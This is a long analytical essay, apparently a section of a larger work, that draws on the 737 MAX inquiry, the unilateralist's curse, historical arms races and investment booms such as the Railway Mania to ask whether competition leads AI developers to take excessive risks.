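JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors in the committee's report, with production pressures first. The investigators found that everyone working on the programme could see the pressure to keep to the schedule. They also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

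If these findings are right, some people at Boeing knew things that the regulator and the pilots needed to know, so ignorance was again only part of the problem. In such a company, more research into the danger will help only if the results reach someone who is free to act on them.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. An official limit is an estimate of the real one, so a developer that treats them as the same can pass the real limit without breaking a rule.

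Inquiries like these begin with a disaster and work backwards. Many aircraft programmes have tight schedules and do not end in crashes, so the 737 MAX alone cannot show how much schedule pressure increased the risk. The O-ring case is stronger in this respect, because engineers had objected to the design in writing years before the accident.

### The most optimistic judge

Even well-informed and unbiased developers can pass a limit if any one of them can act alone. Suppose several laboratories are each deciding whether to release a technology that would do more harm than good. Each wants what is best for everyone and makes its own estimate of the value of releasing it. The estimates are right on average, but some are too high and others too low. The technology comes out if even one laboratory's estimate is above zero.

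*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives this problem its name. If each of N judges independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking the action is worthwhile, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, the action's true value is −1 and the judges' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one acts is then 58 per cent with five judges and 82 per cent with ten.

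The same thing happens in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

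In Polborn's model, the most reckless rival sets the pace because it most wants to win. Here the judge who acts may want the same thing as the others and act only because its estimate is the highest. The problem is that the highest estimate decides, not that the judges know too little. Together the five judges have quite good information, and if they decided by majority vote, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent.

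Without a vote, each judge can set a higher bar and act only if the action would still look worthwhile assuming everyone else has judged it harmful. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of four judges should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above zero. This is a lot to ask of people, and the researchers suggest that deferring to laws or shared institutions will often be more practical.

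The calculation assumes that the developers make independent errors. Developers who read the same research and run the same tests will share many of their mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistake, having ten developers instead of one would not make it more likely that someone goes ahead, but a vote among them would no longer help either.

The curse can also prevent useful agreements. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each state has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one state will block it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues against the usual warnings that some unilateral action is valuable. The model partly supports this, since a good idea is more likely to go ahead when many people are free to try it. The argument for holding back is strongest when the action would be hard to undo.

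### When the harm comes later

A developer that knows the odds exactly can still go too far if the gains come now and the harm comes later. People often show present bias, which means that they give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Economists commonly write the value of a series of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period, and β is an extra discount factor applied to all future payoffs. This β is unrelated to the one in the earlier profit formula. A person has no present bias if β = 1, and counts all future payoffs at half their usual value if β = 0.5.

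Suppose that in the twenty-step example the loss arrives a year after the step that causes it. For simplicity, let δ be 1 and β be 0.5. A developer that counts only its own loss continues while 52.5/k is below 10, that is, while at least six steps are left. It therefore takes fifteen steps instead of ten, and the total risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

A year earlier, this developer would have planned to stop after ten steps. Both the gain and the loss from the eleventh step were then in the future, so β reduced them by the same proportion. When the eleventh step arrives, the gain is immediate, so β reduces only the loss and the developer changes its mind. Ordinary discounting does not cause this reversal. A developer with a low δ cares less about later harm but keeps to its plan.

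Present bias causes harm here only because the limit is uncertain. The developer would stop at a known limit, because even half of 105 is far more than 10. To stop before an uncertain limit, a biased developer needs more precise information than an unbiased one. An unbiased developer would stop before a range of ten steps that might contain the limit, but a biased one would enter even a range of six.

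Economists have mostly studied present bias in individuals' choices about things like saving, health and effort, so it is less clear how much it affects companies. A manager who collects a bonus this year and expects to leave before any harm appears will make similar choices even without present bias.

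## What do arms races show?

States in an arms race have to guess whether a rival is arming to attack or out of fear. Arms races have lasted long enough, and left enough records, for historians to study moments when one side could have stopped.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma, as Jervis (1978) uses the term in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. For example, a state that builds a fleet to protect its shipping can also use it to blockade other countries. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each had good reason to worry about the other's navy. Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared the German fleet because Germany also had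 an army that could conquer Britain, whereas a British naval victory would not enable Britain to conquer Germany.

Leaders make this worse when they don't see how they look to other countries. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, assured a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Anyone who believes this will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions, and will think that building more weapons costs only money. Leaders can also miss the possibility that both sides could hold back. A British army memo of 1903 covered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan but, as Jervis points out, left out the possibility that neither would.

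The opposite mistake is just as dangerous. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy.

According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't. In the assurance game described earlier, stopping while the rival races is worth 0, and a player should stop if it thinks the probability that its rival will stop is above two thirds. If stopping alone is worth 1, a probability of one half is enough. If stopping alone means ruin, with a payoff of −10, the player has to be 92 per cent sure. A state that could survive being cheated can therefore wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one may arm at the first ambiguous sign.

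### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model gives the rate at which two countries' arms, x and y, change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how strongly the cost of existing arms restrains further building. The terms g and h represent grievances that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

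Suppose both countries have a reaction of 0.9, a restraint of 1.0 and a grievance of 10. When each has 100 units of arms, its reaction to the rival's arms raises its rate of building by 90, restraint from its own arms lowers it by 100, and its grievance raises it by 10. These effects cancel, so each country's arms settle at 100. If neither country reacted to the other, they would settle at 10, so mutual reaction makes both arsenals ten times as large without giving either side an advantage.

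If the reaction is 1.1 instead, the upward push always exceeds the downward one, and arms grow without limit. Starting with no arms, each country has about 170 units after ten years and about 640 after twenty. Removing the grievance then would not end the race, because each country's arms would still give the other enough reason to build.

This can be prevented if just one country reacts less strongly. If one side reacts at 1.1 and the other at 0.8, arms settle at 175 and 150. Adding a country can have the opposite effect. Two countries that react at 0.6 settle at 25 units each, but if a third joins and all three react to both of the others at that rate, their arms grow without limit. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that when countries react with a delay, arms levels can start to rise and fall in cycles once the delay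 passes certain critical values.

The actors in Richardson's arms race model don't make choices. According to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This makes them a useful contrast with the economic models, in which rivals reason about what to do, but the equations cannot explain why a government decides to stop or fails to.

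### A naval race that was soon decided

Germany began building a fleet under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted it to reach two thirds of Britain's strength in large warships. He hoped it would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier designs obsolete. Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. A leader that makes a breakthrough can lose much of its lead if its rival can copy the new design.

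Germany planned three large ships a year in 1906 and raised this to four in 1908. Britain responded with a huge building programme in 1909 and new taxes. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany would have needed 30 to meet Tirpitz's ratio. The historian Dirk Bönker writes in *The Making of a Naval Race*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that clear-headed observers in both countries recognised almost at once that Britain had won.

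Germany kept building anyway. Several chancellors wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz had enough power to block one, and talks failed after the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. Britain mainly wanted a cheaper way to stay ahead. Shipbuilders, newspapers, political parties and popular navy leagues in both countries supported the build-up, and many people had come to see a powerful navy as a mark of a great nation.

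Winston Churchill, then head of the Royal Navy, proposed a pause in shipbuilding, which he called a naval holiday. Bönker dismisses such talk as propaganda. The International Churchill Society (2015) disagrees, citing a report by the German ambassador that Churchill was completely serious. But it also notes that Germany's rulers, Britain's opposition leaders and members of the British government opposed the plan, so it had little chance even if Churchill was sincere.

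Bönker does not think the naval race caused the decision for war in 1914, although it made Britain and Germany more hostile to each other. Until well after 1906, Britain was building warships mainly with France and Russia in mind, and many historians of the Royal Navy now think earlier accounts exaggerated the German challenge.

### The atomic bomb without a German rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. The online essay *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany had decided against a comparable effort. The Allies could not be sure of this until late 1944, when an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project.

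Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being designed, then asked to leave. A remark by General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had already shaken him in March 1944. Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A writer in The New York Review of Books who had talked to Rotblat knew of no other scientist who left for this reason.

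*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons that Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing about forty years later, as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, but CERN Courier also reports that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

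Security officials insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. He pretended to be leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Any colleagues who might have followed his example therefore didn't know his real reason.

Germany, the enemy that had prompted the Manhattan Project, surrendered on 8 May 1945. The first atomic bomb test took place ten weeks later, on 16 July. The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, so continuing was not necessarily a mistake. But the work went on almost without pause after Germany's defeat, which is hard to explain as a reaction to Germany.

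The physicists did consider one reason to stop. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, told Arthur Compton that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the sea or air and destroy all life. Compton at first thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. He later settled on the three-in-a-million limit mentioned above. With about 2.3 billion people alive then, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

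The calculation compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose it, because the reaction could spread only if energy built up faster than it escaped. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that radiation would always carry energy away faster, even on very generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses. They ended their report, dated August 1946, a year after the test, by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The report remained secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger.

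The physicists were right about the air, but bomb designers later seriously underestimated the energy of a hydrogen bomb. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, record that a test released the energy of 14 million tonnes of TNT, when the designers had expected 2 to 8 million. Polborn explains that they had ignored a form of lithium in the fuel because they thought it was almost inert. Unlike the bomb designers, who were trying to predict the most likely result, Teller and his colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

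### The hydrogen bomb and an offer nobody made

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs. The committee judged that the project had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

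They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build a hydrogen bomb. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb just as well with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge. This would have been a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if named others do the same. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test by another power.

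Supporters of the bomb believed that if the Soviet Union built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain" (quoted in Jervis), so they thought that stopping alone could be ruinous for the United States. The committee thought it would do little harm because the country could still retaliate.

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a design comparable to the American one in November 1955. The Soviets took six years to succeed, although the committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that they would do so within a decade.

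This error weakens the case for the unconditional promise more than the case for the pledge. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint alone might not have stopped them. But nobody invited the Soviet Union to join a pledge, so we don't know whether it would have accepted. In the same report, the committee also asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for faster work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it was not proposing an end to the arms race.

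### The missile gap and the stockpiles

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. An official panel, the Gaither committee, had warned of the danger in 1957, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still built up a force of 1,054 land-based long-range missiles by 1967.

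Nuclear stockpiles grew even more. The American figures below are official, while the Soviet ones are later estimates.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |

The United States multiplied its stockpile about sixtyfold in the 1950s and ended the decade with more than eleven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. After 1967 the US total fell, yet the Soviet total grew almost fivefold. Neither pattern fits a simple version of Richardson's model, in which each side responds to the number of weapons the other has. But either government may have been responding to the size, accuracy and range of the other's weapons, which warhead totals leave out.

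The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank, uses this kind of evidence to argue that American restraint did not lead others to hold back, and that American action sometimes led to Soviet inaction. An older essay republished by the institute denies that the two countries were in an arms race at all, even though each watched the other's weapons almost desperately. These arguments count against the idea that one side's restraint is enough to make the other hold back. They don't rule out a joint stop, since a country that ignores its rival's unilateral cuts may still accept a deal, and the superpowers did later agree to limit some weapons.

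### Four explanations

Each of the usual explanations for arms races implies something different about what would happen if a rival stopped.

| Explanation | If the rival stopped | Support in these episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the enemy | Building would slow | Britain's programme of 1909 |
| Domestic and bureaucratic interests | Building would continue | Germany's fleet after Britain had won |
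| Scientific attraction | Work would continue until scientists solved the problem | Los Alamos in 1945 |
| Rational deterrence | Building would stop once retaliation was secure | The advisory committee's trust in existing atomic bombs |

Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher whom Smith quotes, considers the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". He argues that armaments policy follows its own internal demands. The German navy fits this view well, but Britain's response to Germany does not, so the two explanations may apply to different countries in the same race. Internal demands and reactions to a rival can also reinforce each other, because an admiral who wants more ships needs a threatening rival to justify them.

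The scientific appeal of the work probably does more to explain why individual scientists stayed on weapons projects than why governments funded them. But it can still influence a government that relies on scientists for advice. Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb design of 1951 was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it, although his committee's objections in 1949 had been partly moral.

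Deterrence can justify a large arsenal even if nobody makes an error or has a vested interest. Suppose that, to deter a surprise attack, a country wants 200 warheads to survive one. If an attack would destroy 90 per cent of its warheads, it needs 2,000. If the rival improves its missiles and could destroy 95 per cent, it needs 4,000, so a purely defensive policy also produces action and reaction. Stronger shelters would reduce the number again, which is why some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. But to justify 31,000 warheads this way, planners would have had to expect to lose more than 99 per cent of them. Many of those warheads were for battlefield use, which this simple form of deterrence does not explain.

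### Testing for action and reaction

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Their spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts when reaction outweighs restraint. But spending can also grow this way because each country's arms industry keeps demanding more, or because both countries are responding to a third. Richardson acknowledged that other wars had not followed arms races.

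Later researchers looked for direct evidence that one country's military spending changes in response to another's. Smith reports that most reviews of this work find only limited evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan seemed to be one of the better cases. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fit a Richardson-type model, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found no agreement among studies on whether the two countries were in an arms race. RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-examined a model of American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets and concluded that the model might not describe the world very well.

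The weak results do not show that states ignore each other. Researchers have to choose whether to measure budgets or weapons, decide how quickly a country could react, and convert currencies, and their findings often change with these choices. A test may fail because the theory is wrong or because one of these choices was. Having so many choices also makes it easy for researchers to keep adjusting a model until it confirms what they already believed.

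Tests might also miss a reaction because governments respond to what they believe their rivals have, and they can be wrong. In the case of the missile gap, American officials were responding to Soviet missiles that did not exist, so a test that used the true number of Soviet missiles would find little connection. A better test would use each government's estimates from the time, but these often stay secret for decades.

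### Is there an AI arms race?

In 2015 AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". The phrase "AI arms race" soon became popular with both people who wanted more military AI and people who wanted less.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that there was no AI arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank, and its greatest benefits to a country may come from civilian uses. Scharre also applied a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which rivals in an arms race raise their military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, instead of the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the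 defence budget, which was far too little to qualify.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the release of ChatGPT the following month drew attention to general-purpose systems built by companies. Researchers now often describe the rivalry as a race between states towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, as Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues do in their models. Because companies pay for most of the work, the rivalry would still not be an arms race under Wallace's definition unless military spending surged.

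This result reflects the definition more than the danger, because a test based on total spending can miss a race for a technology that is cheap compared with an army. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which was also about 0.7 per cent of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the Second World War, yet it produced the most important weapon of the war.

Scharre preferred to call the rivalry a security dilemma, and worried that each side would automate more of its forces to keep up with the other's speed until humans could no longer control the fighting. He compared this with automated trading, which has caused sudden market crashes. War has no equivalent of the financial regulators who can halt trading when prices move too fast.

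He also warned that believing in a race could itself be dangerous, because armed forces might skip safety tests in order to be first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000. The example shows the danger of haste, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival.

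*Are you really in a race?* argues that in the 1940s and again in the 1950s, well-meaning and very able people urged the United States to sprint against an enemy that was not sprinting. People working on AI may repeat this mistake if they assume they are in a race.

Calling a competition an arms race can help cause one in an assurance game, where each government prefers to stop if the other does. The label can make one government too unsure of its rival to stop, which gives the rival good reason to race as well. It makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where each government does better by racing whatever the other does.

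Nobody seems to have measured how much the label changes what governments do, and avoiding the label is also risky. In 1942 the Allies could not reliably rule out a German bomb, and if Germany had been building one, waiting could have been disastrous. The stronger criticism of the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up is that both continued after better intelligence had arrived.

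## What do technology booms show?

In a technology boom, companies and investors spend heavily on a new technology before they know how much customers will pay for it. Historians can later compare the forecasts with the results, which is harder to do for an arms race.

### Why too many firms enter

Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) is the clearest test of how overconfidence can crowd a market. Players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. If the market had room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out neither gained nor lost. Nine entrants would together break even, because the five losers would lose the same $50 that the four winners gained. With eleven entrants, the average entrant would lose about $1.80.

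Players were ranked by chance in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or a quiz in others. More of them entered when skill counted, and profits were lower. A general taste for gambling cannot explain this, because the same people played under both rules, with the same prizes and losses.

The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. In their skill rounds, entrants lost money as a group. Many correctly predicted that the average entrant would lose, but expected to do better themselves. They seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers were good at quizzes too.

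Business founders show similar optimism. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found in 1988 that 81 per cent of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70 per cent chance of success, but only 39 per cent said the same of businesses like theirs. In later experiments, however, people crowded into markets with easy tasks and avoided those with hard ones, so overconfidence may not draw too many firms into a field as difficult as advanced AI.

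Self-selection could affect safety as well as profit. If the people who enter a dangerous field are those who most trust their own precautions, each will see the others as the main danger, which is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium". The experiment did not test whether this happens.

### The Railway Mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that investors spent about £44 million on railways in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. Railway shares had peaked in the summer of 1845, and by October 1849 they had lost 64 per cent of their value.

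The official forecasts were modest, at about 7 per cent a year on the money invested. Odlyzko lists how far costs and revenues missed their targets. Applied to a line with a forecast cost of £100,000, and taking the middle of the range for revenue, those errors give this result:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £11,700 | £7,600 |
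| Share of revenue spent on running the line | 40% | 50% |
| Yearly return on the investment | 7% | 2.5% |

British government debt, which was much safer, paid about 3 per cent in 1844.

Odlyzko thinks the investors were irrational, because they could have seen the danger with simple arithmetic. For all the planned lines to pay as well as investors hoped, total railway revenue had to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s, which was as much as the country paid in tax. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published the key evidence in 1846, but investors ignored it. Most critics of the boom asked where the country would find the money and labour to build the lines, but assumed the finished lines would be profitable.

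Investors also had a reason to distrust warnings. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, that had looked just as reckless but eventually made money. That success made the next warning easier to dismiss, much as safe flights had reassured NASA before the Challenger disaster.

Campbell (2012) defends the investors in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*. He compared the shares of established railways with those of 22 other large companies in each of 417 weeks. The railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for dividend growth over the next few years. Investors had predicted the near future fairly well and priced shares consistently with those predictions, but they did not foresee the later fall in dividends.

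Campbell shows that investors acted sensibly on their expectations, while Odlyzko argues that they had no good grounds for the long-term ones. The two accounts are more compatible than they look, because an investor can value one railway carefully without asking whether the country has enough passengers for all its railways.

The investors were not mostly beginners either. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found that women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied only 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants supplied 31 per cent. Railway directors and promoters also invested large sums, and did no better than other experienced investors. This suggests that many insiders believed their own forecasts, so their sincerity did not show that the forecasts were right.

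### The telecommunications boom

In the early 1990s, four companies had fibre-optic networks that covered the United States. By 2001 there were 19 such networks, and almost all of their owners were bankrupt in 2002 (Hogendorn, 2004, *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*). Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance networks cost around $100 billion.

Some of the optimism came from executives at WorldCom, a large telephone company, who said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Actual growth was much slower.

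Hogendorn nevertheless doubts that companies built too many fibre networks. More than half of the expansion consisted of swaps and leases, in which one company used a route that another had built. Measured only by the routes that companies owned, the industry was about as concentrated as one with eight equally sized firms. But concentration doesn't measure demand, and eight firms can lay far more fibre than customers need.

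*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) stresses that new technology and new regulation had made forecasting very uncertain. A reasonable bet can then fail badly. If $100 billion buys a 10 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion, the bet breaks even on average but loses everything nine times out of ten. Bankruptcies alone therefore don't show that investors were foolish. The railway investors are easier to fault, because their hopes for the whole industry conflicted with figures they could have looked up.

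### AI investment in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. This planned spending is a little over 2 per cent of American GDP. British railway spending in 1847 was more than 7 per cent of GDP, according to Odlyzko.

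The calculation that the railway investors skipped is easy to do roughly for AI. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. Spending of $730 billion then has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. If the companies spend that much every year, the required income rises to about $960 billion a year by the fifth year. These figures overstate what AI has to earn, because some of the spending is not for AI and buildings last longer than five years.

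Executives have argued that spending too little would be worse than spending too much. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in spending too little.

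Each company could be right about this while the industry as a whole spends too much. If four companies invest to win a market that can repay only two, each may sensibly fear being left out, but two will still lose money.

By the autumn, investors had come to doubt that AI spending would pay off. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value in a day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay new data centres. CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI, had lost at least half their value in a month.

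Demand was still growing. A week earlier, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, had reported strong growth in cloud computing (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). But Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was falling sharply (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). The fall in share prices doesn't show whether the spending is a mistake. British railway shares collapsed in the 1840s, but by 1905 the railways were earning far more than the £60 million a year that investors had hoped for.

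### Wasting money is not the same as passing a safety limit

Investors in an unprofitable railway lose their savings, but the line is no more dangerous than a profitable one. A developer can also pass the safe threshold while making plenty of money. Neither overspending nor healthy profits would therefore show whether AI companies are taking too much risk with the technology.

The two failures also differ in who is harmed and in what stops them. Investors mostly risk their own money, and they eventually learn from falling prices that they have built too much. A catastrophe also harms people who never agreed to the risk, and developers may get no similar warning beforehand.

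Suppose a company invests $100 billion for a 20 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion. Its expected profit is $100 billion, so the investment is a good one for the company. If the project also carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost everyone else $50 trillion, other people's expected loss is $500 billion. When executives compare overinvesting with underinvesting, they usually weigh only the financial risk to their own company.

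### How a boom could make developers less careful

**Debt.** A company that borrows $50 billion at 8 per cent owes $4 billion a year in interest, so three more months of safety testing would cost it $1 billion in interest before it earned anything. Heavy debt can also tempt owners to gamble at their lenders' expense, as in the earlier example.

There is good evidence of a link between debt and safety in ordinary workplaces. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with companies' debts and when their cash flow fell. It is less clear whether a similar link exists for catastrophic risks from AI. The financing worries that Reuters describes are mainly about smaller companies that rent out computers, while the largest companies have big profits to draw on. Financial pressure could still affect an AI developer that has promised to pay for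 computers whether or not it has a product ready.

Managers of listed companies have to satisfy investors every quarter. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. This suggests that some managers cut corners on safety to meet forecasts.

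There is much less evidence for AI. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 147 points in September 2026, the day after AI executives called for a slowdown. The drop was well under 1 per cent, and one day's trading cannot show that investors would punish a company for being cautious. Shareholders also stand to lose if a company causes a disaster. Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares that autumn, may provide a better test.

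**Shortened testing.** In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Haste probably contributed to the V-22 and 737 MAX crashes described earlier, but neither aircraft was the product of an investment boom, so the crashes don't show that booms lead to skipped tests.

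A bust could bring a different danger, because more developers could afford to train dangerous systems if AI computers became cheap. When the telecommunications boom ended, American companies sold international networks worth over $30 billion for about $4 billion, according to an OECD estimate that Caslon cites. That a bust in AI would have a similar effect is conjecture, and the computers might be out of date by the time prices fell.

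A bust might also slow development. UBS analysts quoted by Reuters thought pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. But the British financial crisis of 1847 barely interrupted railway building. Even in 1850, with shares near their lowest, companies spent more on construction than in any year before 1845. They had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them and getting none.

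### The case for booms

Some writers think this kind of excess is useful. The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that speculation pays for the infrastructure of each new technology. A crash usually follows, and then a longer period in which people in the rest of the economy learn to use that infrastructure.

In *Boom* (2024), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that a bubble can solve a coordination problem. Chip factories and data centres are each a poor investment if nobody is building the other. Shared enthusiasm leads people to build both at once, even though a cautious investor looking at either project alone would turn it down.

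The railways give this argument some support. Britain's network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles, and Odlyzko accepts that one can easily argue that the economy as a whole gained from the Mania. Odlyzko (2016) also thinks that central planners in the 1840s would probably have built an even less efficient system than the boom did. Excess capacity from the telecommunications boom helped make long-distance calls and internet services cheaper, according to *The Schumpeterian Wave in Telecommunications*.

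An AI boom may leave less behind than the fibre-optic boom did, because computer chips become outdated within years, while a cable can carry traffic for decades after its first owner goes bankrupt. Power lines and buildings would last longer than the chips, as would any knowledge gained from training the models.

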